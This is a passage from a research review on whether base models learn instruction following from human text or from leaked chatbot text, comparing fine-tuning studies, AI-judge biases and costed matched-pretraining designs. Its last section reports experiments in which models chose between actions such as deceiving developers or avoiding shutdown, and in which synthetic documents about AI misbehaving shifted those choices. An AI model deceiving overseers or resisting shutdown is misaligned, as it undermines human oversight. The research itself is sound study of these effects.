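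The difference between 3.42 and 4.34 is therefore hard to interpret. URIAL's answers were also more than twice as long as those with ordinary examples, and some of the extra length may have been useful. People agreed with GPT's comparisons 87.8% of the time, but people can also favor an answer for its friendly tone and tidy lists. A version of URIAL with equally detailed replies in the style of a 2015 web forum would show how much of the gain depends on the imitation.

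### Fine-tuning on poems and computer code

Hewitt and colleagues came closest to keeping assistant text out of both pretraining and fine-tuning, although that wasn't their main aim. As a precaution, they used two base models, and the models' dates make this precaution stronger. Llama-2-7B may have trained on instruction data but not on ChatGPT's replies. The developers of OLMo-7B-Feb2024 didn't deliberately add instruction data, but the model came out more than a year after ChatGPT and could have trained on ChatGPT conversations from the web. If both models give the same result, attributing it to assistant text requires assuming that the text reached them by different routes and had much the same effect.

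In the first experiment, the researchers fine-tuned the models on only the replies in the LIMA dataset, without the requests. The models could learn what a good reply looks like but not which request it belongs to. A language model then compared their answers with those of copies fine-tuned on both requests and replies. A 50% win rate would mean equal quality. Llama 2 won 43.3% of the comparisons, up from 2.4% for the base model, and OLMo won 43.7%, up from 4.7%.

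The base models must therefore already have been able to match replies to requests. Hewitt and colleagues tested this by comparing the probabilities a base model assigned to the real reply to a request and to a reply written for a different request. The real reply was more probable 80.4% of the time for Llama 2 and 74.5% for OLMo, and ordinary fine-tuning didn't raise either figure. However, a model could get many of these right by topic alone, because text about mascarpone is more probable than text about tax returns after a request for a tiramisu recipe.

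The prompts labelled the speakers as user and assistant, which might have led the models to imitate chatbots. Replacing the labels with A and B made little difference, and Llama 2 still won 41.8% of its comparisons.

Next, the researchers fine-tuned both models on one narrow task at a time. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each version won against the copy with ordinary fine-tuning.

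| Fine-tuning data | Llama 2 7B | OLMo 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.4% | 4.7% |
| Python programs | 16.9% | 10.4% |
| School mathematics | 23.7% | 30.3% |
| Poems | 22.9% | 21.9% |
| Recipes | 14.6% | 21.5% |
| Chess games | 2.1% | 6.3% |

The row for poems is the most useful one here. The dataset had only 571 poems, many of them famous, each preceded by a request to write a poem with that title. Yet the resulting model answered a question about how the US states got their names with an explanation in prose. Neither Llama 2's corpus nor Shakespeare's verse contains ChatGPT's replies, so it is very hard to attribute this behaviour to those replies. The mathematics and Python datasets date from 2021 and support the same conclusion. Only the chess dataset failed to produce instruction following, as models trained on it answered almost every request with chess moves.

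Finally, Hewitt and colleagues tried three handwritten rules in place of fine-tuning. For each possible next token $w$ after the text $x$, they multiplied the base model's probability by one derived from the rules:

$$p(w \mid x) = \frac{p_{\text{base}}(w \mid x)\, p_{\text{rules}}(w \mid x)}{Z(x)},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the results add up to 1. One rule makes the end of the reply more likely as the reply gets longer. Another discourages repeated tokens. The third raises or lowers the probability of 15 particular words by fixed amounts, and makes "I" less likely, for example, because base models often use it to begin a needless refusal. With all three rules, Llama 2 won 24.4% of its comparisons. Without the rule about endings it won only 10.4%.

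Llama 2 was not a good assistant. It won a quarter of its comparisons with a modest assistant, and many of its answers were coherent but not very helpful. It tended to repeat itself, fail to stop or begin in the wrong way, but crude corrections were enough to reduce these faults. The experiments therefore suggest that its main problem wasn't an inability to tell what was being requested.

### Four old models with the same fine-tuning

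These studies used capable base models, and older ones may not do as well. *How Far Can Camels Go?* (Wang, Ivison and colleagues, 2023) fine-tuned four models of about 7 billion parameters on the same mixture of datasets. All four were pretrained on data from before ChatGPT, so the comparison is within one era. GPT-4 compared each model's answers to 805 requests with those of davinci-003. The table gives the percentage of each model's answers that GPT-4 preferred, along with two test scores.

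| Base model | Preferred to davinci-003 | MMLU | GSM8K |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia 6.9B | 23.5% | 34.8% | 16.0% |
| OPT 6.7B | 25.9% | 32.6% | 13.5% |
| LLaMA 1 7B | 48.6% | 44.8% | 25.0% |
| Llama 2 7B | 57.3% | 49.2% | 37.0% |

Pythia and Llama 2 are almost 34 points apart on open-ended requests. Wang and colleagues think the amount of pretraining is the likely reason. LLaMA 1 was trained on about three times as many tokens as Pythia, and Llama 2 on almost seven times as many. ChatGPT text in pretraining, model size, and the fine-tuning data can't explain any of the gap. The 2.4-point difference between Pythia and OPT could be due to chance with 805 requests.

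Suppose that a recent 7B base model reached 65% after the same fine-tuning. Its lead of more than 40 points over Pythia would not be strong evidence that assistant text in pretraining makes a model easier to turn into an assistant, because Llama 2, which was pretrained without such text, would trail it by less than 8 points. That gap is smaller than the 8.7 points between the two generations of LLaMA.

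### Assistant text in the examples

Wang and colleagues' mixture included replies from GPT-4 and ChatGPT, so all four models had trained on assistant text before testing, although none had done so in pretraining. The comparison between the base models is still valid because they all received the same examples. However, the models' tone, apologies and frequent lists can't serve as evidence of what models learn from human writing.

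The obvious remedy is to use examples that people wrote. Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 13B LLaMA 1 separately on each of a dozen datasets, so we can see what human-written examples change. In the table, reply length is relative to Dolly, a set of about 15,000 examples that people wrote from scratch.

| Dataset | Source of the replies | Average reply length | Preferred to davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
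| Flan V2 | Existing language datasets | 0.3 | 3.2% |
| Dolly | People | 1.0 | 13.7% |
| Open Assistant | People | 2.3 | 58.1% |
| Baize | ChatGPT | 0.6 | 21.9% |
| Alpaca | davinci-003 | 0.7 | 21.9% |
| GPT4-Alpaca | Mostly GPT-4 | 1.8 | 63.1% |
| ShareGPT | Various chatbots | 3.9 | 70.5% |

The datasets with long replies scored well whether people or chatbots wrote them. People wrote both Dolly and Open Assistant, yet Open Assistant comes within 5 points of GPT4-Alpaca, while Baize scores only 21.9% with replies from ChatGPT. ShareGPT's 57-point lead over Dolly therefore doesn't measure the benefit of using chatbots' replies. Dolly is a reasonable choice for keeping chatbots' words out of the fine-tuning, but a low score after training on it doesn't show that the base model lacks some ability.

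Dolly and Open Assistant also date from 2023, when their contributors could have used ChatGPT and picked up its habits. Poems and Python programs from before 2022, which Hewitt and colleagues used successfully, are safer, and Stack Exchange answers from the same period would provide longer and more varied replies.

### AI judges

The scores in the last table may reflect GPT-4's preferences as much as the models' quality. Across the datasets, the share of answers that GPT-4 preferred had a correlation of 0.96 with the average number of unique tokens in an answer. Wang and colleagues doubt that GPT-4 preferred answers only for their token counts, and longer answers can be better. But human judges didn't always agree with GPT-4. It gave a 7B model trained on the full mixture a higher score than a 65B model trained only on human-written examples, 48.6% against 43.4%. When people judged whether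 each answer was acceptable, the 65B model seemed to do better.

Raghavendra and colleagues fine-tuned one copy of Llama 3 8B on LIMA's examples and another on 1,000 school mathematics problems. The mathematics-trained copy solved more problems, but GPT-4o preferred the LIMA-trained copy's answers when it judged whole answers, even though many of them were wrong.

This bias matters especially for comparisons between old and new models. If a new base model has picked up ChatGPT's style from the web, an AI judge may score it higher for that alone. Researchers would then conclude that assistant text improves instruction following when it had only changed the model's style. Hewitt and colleagues used a version of the test that corrects for length, but even a short answer can sound like ChatGPT. The same problem affects a side experiment by Zhou and colleagues, which used ChatGPT as the judge.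 Selecting Stack Exchange training answers that resembled an assistant's raised a 7B LLaMA's score by half a point on a six-point scale.

Requests with a definite requirement avoid most of this. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, had labelers check whether a model kept to limits such as answering in two paragraphs or fewer. A simple program can count paragraphs without favoring answers that begin with a compliment. For requests without such a requirement, people can judge whether each answer fulfills the request before saying which they prefer.

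The table shows where ChatGPT's influence could have entered each study.

| Study | Latest pretraining data | Examples or prompt | Main judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Askell and colleagues | 2021 at the latest | By people, before ChatGPT | People |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Before ChatGPT | By people, before ChatGPT | People |
| Zhou and colleagues | 2022, with 9% undated | By people, partly in an assistant's tone | People |
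| Lin and colleagues, Llama 2 | September 2022 | By people, in ChatGPT's style | GPT-4 |
| Hewitt and colleagues, Llama 2 with poems | September 2022 | Poems | A language model |
| Wang and colleagues | 2020 to 2022 | Partly by GPT-4 and ChatGPT | GPT-4 |

Only the two oldest studies are free of ChatGPT's influence throughout. Their prompting and fine-tuning were also done before there was a finished chatbot to imitate, so their agreement with the later work is valuable.

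### Which version of the hypothesis the old models support

The best-supported part of the hypothesis is that a base model can learn from human writing how requests and answers go together, so that a short prompt or a little fine-tuning is enough to make it respond to requests. GPT-3, Anthropic's early models, LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 all did this, but some base models, such as Pythia and OPT, can't do it well.

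There is also decent evidence that a large model's factual knowledge comes from pretraining. When Wang and colleagues fine-tuned the 65B LLaMA 1 on their full mixture, its MMLU score rose only from 58.7% to 59.2%. The 7B model's score rose from 31.5% to 44.8%, but it didn't necessarily learn many new facts. Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues showed that practice with a test's format can produce similar gains.

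The evidence is weaker for the claim that nearly all capabilities come from pretraining. Fine-tuning the 13B LLaMA 1 on 100,000 examples, including human-written worked solutions, raised its GSM8K score from 14.5% to 40.0%. Both versions had eight solved problems in the prompt, so an unfamiliar format is not a good explanation for the lower score. Defenders of the hypothesis could reply that the model already had the ability and needed more practice to show it, but if training on 100,000 examples only brings out an existing ability, it is hard to say what training would count as teaching a new one.

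Vergara-Browne and colleagues trace much of the dispute to this vagueness. Critics assume that a model which already has an ability should reach its best score after very few examples, and then show that it needs many. Vergara-Browne and colleagues instead use a definition based on the length of the program needed to reach a given score. By that measure, post-training lets a much shorter program reach the same score, so it makes an ability easier to use even where pretraining supplied it.

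Recent work still leans towards the hypothesis. *A Layer-wise Analysis of Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2026) calls it a dominant view that fine-tuning mainly brings out what a model already has, and cites Zhou and colleagues' small dataset and Lin and colleagues' work on word choice among the evidence. *Represented but misread* (2026), which is more critical, reports that the hypothesis holds for how a model represents a text internally but not for the model as a whole, because post-training also changes how the model uses that representation to answer a question. The changes reached the early layers and affected the quality of the model's judgments. In some models, including Gemma 3, less of the relevant information was available at the point where the model answers.

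Contamination leaves post-training less to change, so if a study of a recent model finds only a small change, earlier exposure to assistant text may be the reason. That exposure wouldn't explain a large change, so the criticisms in *Represented but misread* and by Raghavendra and colleagues hold up fairly well even though they concern recent models. Supporters of the hypothesis have more need of evidence from older models.

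None of these studies measures how much easier it is to turn a recent base model into an assistant because its corpus contains assistant text. Hewitt and colleagues' poems would be a good starting point because fine-tuning on them adds no assistant text. A researcher could fine-tune LLaMA 1, Llama 2 and several recent models of similar size on the same 571 poems, then count how often each model follows instructions. If the recent models did no better than Llama 2, there would be little sign that chatbot conversations in their corpora had helped. If they did much better, data quality and longer training could also explain the difference, as they could for Llama 2's lead over Pythia.

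## Training a small matched pair when corrections fall short

An old model that shows a behaviour is evidence that human writing was enough to produce it, so no new training is needed. But if Pythia, OPT and LLaMA 1 all lack a behaviour that recent models have, and the usual checks can't rule out the older models' weakness or an unfamiliar format as the cause, testing a fourth old model is unlikely to help.

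The effect may also be smaller than the spread among old models, and no correction for size or prompt format is accurate enough to identify the cause of such a small gap. Finally, the claim may be about one component of recent corpora, such as leaked ChatGPT conversations, and a comparison with old models can't separate its effect from those of the other components.

In these cases the researcher needs a matched pair, which is cheaper than the cost of commercial models suggests.

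### An early and a late crawl

The simplest pair uses two web crawl snapshots, for example from 2021 and 2024. The researcher cleans both with the same rules, draws the same number of tokens from each, and trains a model on each sample with the same architecture, tokenizer and learning-rate schedule. A difference between the models could then come from the age of the text or from a change in the kinds of website the crawler visited, but not from size, tokenizer or recipe.

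A third model trained on a 2018 snapshot gives some idea of how much these other changes matter. If $b_t$ is the rate of the behaviour in the model trained on year $t$, the quantity of interest is

$$(b_{2024} - b_{2021}) - (b_{2021} - b_{2018}).$$

If the rates are 10%, 14% and 27%, the earlier change is 4 points and the later one is 13. Subtracting the first from the second leaves 9 points for assistant text. This assumes that human writing on the web would have kept changing at the same pace, which isn't guaranteed. *TiC-LM* (Li, Armandpour and colleagues, 2025) divided Common Crawl into 114 monthly sets and found that the shares of Wikipedia and news pages dropped sharply in 2017. Anyone comparing text from before and after that drop could mistake it for ordinary drift.

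Li and colleagues also followed a good processing rule of never letting later months affect earlier ones. They removed duplicates only within each month and left out a popular quality classifier because its developers had trained it on pages from the whole period.

Models that differ by year are not always matched pairs. In *Scaling Point-in-Time Language Models*, Kelly, Schwab and colleagues (2026) trained on FineWeb in chronological order and saved a checkpoint for each year from 2013 to 2024, so the 2024 checkpoint has trained for much longer than the 2013 one. Li and colleagues retrained some models from scratch, but gave the last model about twice as many tokens as the first.

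### Adding assistant text to a fixed corpus

The stronger design is a clean ablation, which also holds the human text fixed. The researcher makes two copies of a corpus from before 2022, replaces the same small part with assistant text in one and neutral text in the other, and trains a model on each. Every other document stays in the same place in the training order.

Adding known assistant text to a clean corpus lets researchers control exactly how much it contains, but the result applies to the text they chose, which may not resemble what a crawler picks up. Deleting assistant text from a recent corpus sounds more realistic, but detectors would miss some of it and mistakenly flag some human writing, so deletion would change the mix of human writing.

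The choice of neutral text determines what the experiment tests. Suppose the assistant text includes a request for help with a wine stain and a chatbot's reply. Replacing it with a random news story tests the effect of the whole exchange, including its question-and-answer form. Replacing it with a 2015 forum thread about wine stains tests only the effect of having a chatbot answer instead of a person. Training a model on each kind of replacement takes one extra run and separates the two effects. A fourth version, with an article about stains written by the same chatbot, would show whether the conversational form matters.

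The documents in each version should also be similar in number and length. *Social Priors* (2026), which fine-tunes an existing model on descriptions of AI users, generated 13,435 pairs of documents, removed 75 after quality checks, and dropped another 267 to balance the lengths. It also warns that its later, regenerated corpus should not be assumed to differ only in the intended change, because the same generating model was run with newer software. It is safer to generate all the text for an experiment at the same time with the same software.

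### Setting the dose

The total number of training tokens should stay the same at every dose of assistant text, so that a model with more assistant text doesn't also get more training. *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations* (2026) keeps the total fixed while mixing ordinary web pages with different numbers of copies of a mathematics test.

Realistic doses vary widely. Based on the phrase counts, roughly 0.01% of Dolma might be conversations with assistants. In a corpus of 28 billion tokens, that is 2.8 million tokens, or about 5,600 conversations of 500 tokens each. At the other extreme, Visokay and colleagues estimate that about a quarter of pages now contain AI text, although most of those pages probably aren't conversations.

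It isn't clear whether a model responds to the share of assistant text or to the total amount. A modern corpus of 15 trillion tokens that is 0.01% assistant text contains 1.5 billion tokens of it. To train on the same amount, the small model would need a share above 5%. Training models at shares of 0%, 0.01%, 0.1%, 1% and 5% covers both possibilities. If the behaviour appears only at 5%, accidental leakage at Dolma's level is unlikely to cause it in models of this size, but a larger model could still have learned it from the larger total.

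The researcher should scatter the conversations through the whole training run to imitate accidental leakage, or put them near the end to imitate instruction data that a developer adds on purpose.

### How many runs to train

To reduce the influence of chance, Penedo and colleagues trained two models on each version of FineWeb, with different seeds and different random samples of the text.

*ReScraper* (2026) shows how more seeds can make a comparison convincing. It compares two ways of cleaning web pages, using five models of 400 million parameters for each. The average scores on a set of tests were 0.154 and 0.142, with standard deviations of 0.0039 and 0.0036. The worst model in the better group beat the best model in the other.

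A single pair could easily have missed it. *Language-Specific Effects of Tokenizer Choice in Multilingual Language Models* (2026) counts a difference between two runs only if it is at least about twice the standard deviation expected from seeds alone. In the ReScraper case that threshold is

$$2\sqrt{0.0039^2 + 0.0036^2} \approx 0.0106,$$

and the true difference is about 0.012. If the scores follow a normal distribution, more than a third of single pairs would fall short of the threshold.

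The number of runs needed for each version is roughly

$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2},$$

where $\sigma$ is the standard deviation between runs and $\delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. This gives an 80% chance of finding a real difference of that size at the usual 5% significance level. If runs vary by 3.3 percentage points, as in the earlier example of seeds, a 10-point effect needs two runs per version and a 5-point effect needs seven. A 2-point effect needs 44, so a small pair is not the answer to every small effect.

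Two runs give a very poor estimate of $\sigma$. Researchers can improve it by pooling the variation within each version across all versions, or by training extra seeds at a smaller size first.

### What it costs

The standard experiment that Penedo and colleagues used for FineWeb suits this purpose. With 1.71 billion parameters and about 28 billion tokens, the compute for one run is

$$6 \times (1.71 \times 10^{9}) \times (2.8 \times 10^{10}) \approx 2.9 \times 10^{20}\ \text{FLOP}.$$

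An H100, a common data-centre chip, can in theory perform about $9.9 \times 10^{14}$ operations per second in the 16-bit formats used for training. Real runs achieve much less, because the chip spends time moving data and waiting for other chips. Two published projects suggest that a third of the maximum is a reasonable estimate. *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reports about 20,000 H100 hours for a run of 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion tokens, which works out at 32% of the maximum. *DatedGPT* (Yan, Tang and colleagues, 2026) reports about 2,000 hours on the older A100 for 1.3 billion parameters and 100 billion tokens, or 35% of that chip's maximum.

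At a third of the maximum, the 28-billion-token run takes

$$\frac{2.9 \times 10^{20}}{3.3 \times 10^{14} \times 3600} \approx 240\ \text{hours}$$

on one H100, or a little over a day on eight. The table applies the same calculation to several experiments and assumes a rental price of $2.50 an hour.

| Experiment | Runs | H100 hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One pair, 1.71B parameters, 28B tokens | 2 | 480 | $1,200 |
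| The same with five seeds per version | 10 | 2,400 | $6,000 |
| One pair, 1.71B parameters, 350B tokens | 2 | 6,000 | $15,000 |
| One pair, 6.9B parameters, 550B tokens | 2 | 40,000 | $100,000 |
| Pythia-6.9B, 1B further tokens | 2 | 70 | $175 |

These figures leave out failed runs, testing and data preparation. They can be reconciled with the 80,000 H100 hours that Penedo and colleagues estimate for their whole project, an average of about 1,100 hours for each of its 70 or so models. The team trained some models on 350 billion tokens, at about 3,000 hours each, so a mix of 47 short runs and 23 long ones would account for the total.

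The option in the last row of the table takes the least compute. It continues training two copies of a clean old model, one with assistant text in the mixture and one without. Like Biderman and colleagues' experiment with pronouns, this shows only the effect of text added at the end of training, but it allows a larger model, and model size may matter more than longer exposure to assistant text.

### What a small model can show

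A pair of 1.71-billion-parameter models is useful only if the models can show the behaviour. Penedo and colleagues chose tests whose scores differed little between runs on different samples of the same corpus, rose fairly steadily during training, and exceeded chance. These criteria also work for behaviours, and a researcher can apply them to a trial run before paying for the rest.

Measures based on probability are the most likely to pass. Li and colleagues struggled to find versions of their dated tests that gave a clear signal when scored by accuracy, even with models of up to 3 billion parameters, so they measured prediction loss instead. Researchers can similarly measure the probability a small base model assigns to "feelings" after "As an AI language model, I don't have", or to an apology after a request. They can also check whether the model tends to answer a bare question or add more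 questions. After fine-tuning, it can probably follow simple limits on length or format.

A small matched pair is a poor choice for studying long conversations, multi-step reasoning or tool use. Tice and colleagues used only single questions with two possible answers because their models, even at 6.9 billion parameters, couldn't handle realistic tasks.

A negative result from a small pair therefore needs to be checked with one extra model trained on a very high dose, say 10% assistant text. If the behaviour appears at 10% but not at 0.1%, the model can learn it, but the lower dose was too small. If it doesn't appear even at 10%, the model may be too weak or the test may not work.

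Several groups have trained models that resemble these designs. None of the three examples below varies only the chatbot conversations, but each is relevant to a tentative finding from the older models.

### Twelve models from twelve years

To keep future information out of financial forecasts, Yan and colleagues trained twelve models from scratch, with cutoffs from 2013 to 2024. Each had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 100 billion tokens. They then fine-tuned each model on roughly 60,000 questions and answers drawn from web pages from its cutoff year.

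A modern language model wrote these questions and answers, but could use only words from the source page and a list of function words such as pronouns and conjunctions. This restriction kept out later facts and probably much of a chatbot's usual vocabulary. The table shows some of the results. IFEval consists of requests with requirements that a program can check, such as a word limit.

| Cutoff | IFEval | HellaSwag | ARC, easier half | Average of seven tests |
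|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2013 | 34.9% | 47.4% | 45.9% | 39.4% |
| 2017 | 33.8% | 50.7% | 47.9% | 40.1% |
| 2024 | 35.3% | 53.6% | 49.6% | 41.8% |

The 2013 model follows instructions as well as the 2024 one. IFEval has about 540 requests, so each score has a standard error of about 2 points, which is larger than any of the differences between years. For comparison, Pythia-1B and OPT-1.3B scored about 17% without this fine-tuning. Scores on HellaSwag and ARC do rise, but slightly more from 2013 to 2017 than from 2017 to 2024. ChatGPT can't explain the rise before 2017, so there is little reason to think it caused the later one.

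This result confirms what LLaMA 1 and Llama 2 suggested, that a base model can learn to follow instructions without assistant text in pretraining. It is better evidence in one respect, because the models share their size, tokenizer and recipe, but it is weaker evidence that assistant text has no effect. Fine-tuning all the models on questions and answers may have hidden a difference between the base models, only one model was trained for each year, and AI text was still much rarer in 2024 than it is now. The models were also trained on FineWeb-Edu, whose filter favours explanatory pages in every year.

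The base models would be the better test. Yan and colleagues say the checkpoints are public, but Kelly and colleagues could not find them when writing their paper, so this is worth checking first. A researcher could give the chatbot story prompts that Šekrst used to all twelve models and look for a jump after 2022, without training anything.

### A model trained on text from before 1931

In *Introducing talkie*, Levine, Duvenaud and Radford (2026) went much further back, training a 13-billion-parameter model called talkie on 260 billion tokens of English text from before 1931, including books, newspapers, patents and court cases. They also trained a "modern twin" on FineWeb with the same architecture and compute. Talkie-lm's *talkie 13b* collection includes the twin for controlled comparisons. By the usual formula, training each model took about $2.0 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP, close to the figure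 for Pythia-12B.

The two models did about equally well at understanding language and handling numbers, but talkie did worse on average, especially on tests of knowledge. Removing questions that would make no sense to someone in 1930 roughly halved the gap. This supports the advice to test old models on topics they could know about, but following it may not be enough, since about half the gap remained.

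Levine and colleagues suspect that poor transcription and a different mix of subjects explain much of the remaining gap. In separate experiments, models trained on ordinary machine transcriptions of old texts learned only 30% as efficiently as models trained on human transcriptions of the same texts. Simple cleaning raised this to about 70%. Two models matched in architecture and compute can therefore still differ in the quality of their training data, even when neither corpus was badly filtered.

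The corpus wasn't perfectly clean either. The model's output included facts about Roosevelt's presidency, the United Nations and the division of Germany. Modern text can get in through misdated library records or modern introductions to old books. Crawl dates are more reliable than library dates.

The post-training is the most interesting part for studying assistants. The researchers first fine-tuned talkie on requests and replies taken from etiquette manuals, cookbooks, encyclopedias and similar works. They then trained it further with Anthropic's Claude as the judge. Claude's average rating of its instruction following rose from 2.0 to 3.4 out of 5. An earlier, smaller version answered in lists after this stage. Neither its corpus nor the reference books explain this chatbot-like habit, so it most likely came from the judge's preferences.

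The starting score of 2.0 suggests that fine-tuning on human reference works left a lot to improve, which slightly tempers the more optimistic results with Llama 2. But the judge was a modern assistant, and Levine and colleagues don't report giving the modern twin the same training. That training would show how much of the low score came from the old corpus.

### Changing the text about AI

Tice and colleagues came closest to the design with a fixed corpus. They tested whether training on text about badly behaved AI systems makes a model behave badly when it plays an AI assistant. They trained four models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on 500 billion tokens of web text and then 50 billion tokens of midtraining data. One corpus was unaltered. For another, they removed text about AI using a list of blocked terms, which flagged 9.3% of the main corpus, and repeated other documents to replace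 it. To each of the other two, they added synthetic documents, about 1% of the total, which described AI systems behaving badly in one corpus and well in the other.

Each test question offered two actions, one of them misaligned, such as deceiving the developers or avoiding shutdown. The table shows how often the base models chose the misaligned action. The synthetic documents covered situations like those in the first set of questions but not those in the second.

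| Text about AI | First set | Second set |
|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 45% | 40% |
| Mostly removed | 31% | 22% |
| Bad behaviour added | 51% | 40% |
| Good behaviour added | 9% | 6% |

The fall from 45% to 9% is far too large to be ordinary variation between runs, but such variation could explain the rise from 45% to 51%. Each version had a single run, and the error bars cover only changes in the wording of the prompt. A model that chose at random would score 50%, so a score of 51% need not reflect any tendency towards bad behaviour.

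The effect of good examples partly survived post-training. With a prompt that asked for helpful, honest and harmless behaviour, the model trained on good examples chose the misaligned action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the unaltered model. But the model trained on bad examples also did better than the unaltered model after post-training, so a base model's score doesn't always predict the score of the assistant built from it.

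These results show that a corpus from before ChatGPT is not a neutral starting point. The main corpus came from DCLM, whose pool of web pages ends in December 2022, according to Li and colleagues. Nearly all the text about AI that the filter removed from it must therefore have been news, fiction, research and argument written before chatbots were common. Removing it lowered the score by 14 points on one set of questions and 18 on the other. A model such as LLaMA 1 may have learned expectations about AI systems from similar text, even though it never trained on a chatbot's replies.

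They also make it more plausible that OLMo 2 learned its first-person AI statements from journalism and fiction about chatbots and not from transcripts.

The differences between the rows suggest that a new pair built by removing text can test something different from one built by adding it. Removing the discussion of AI lowered the misaligned score, but adding good examples to the full corpus lowered it much further. The synthetic documents may also have had a side effect. After post-training, the model trained on good examples throughout scored 74% on the easier ARC questions, against 85% for the unaltered model. Tice and colleagues suggest that a changed document order may have contributed, but they couldn't afford more seeds to check. A smaller pair could keep the order fixed and include several seeds for a fraction of the cost.
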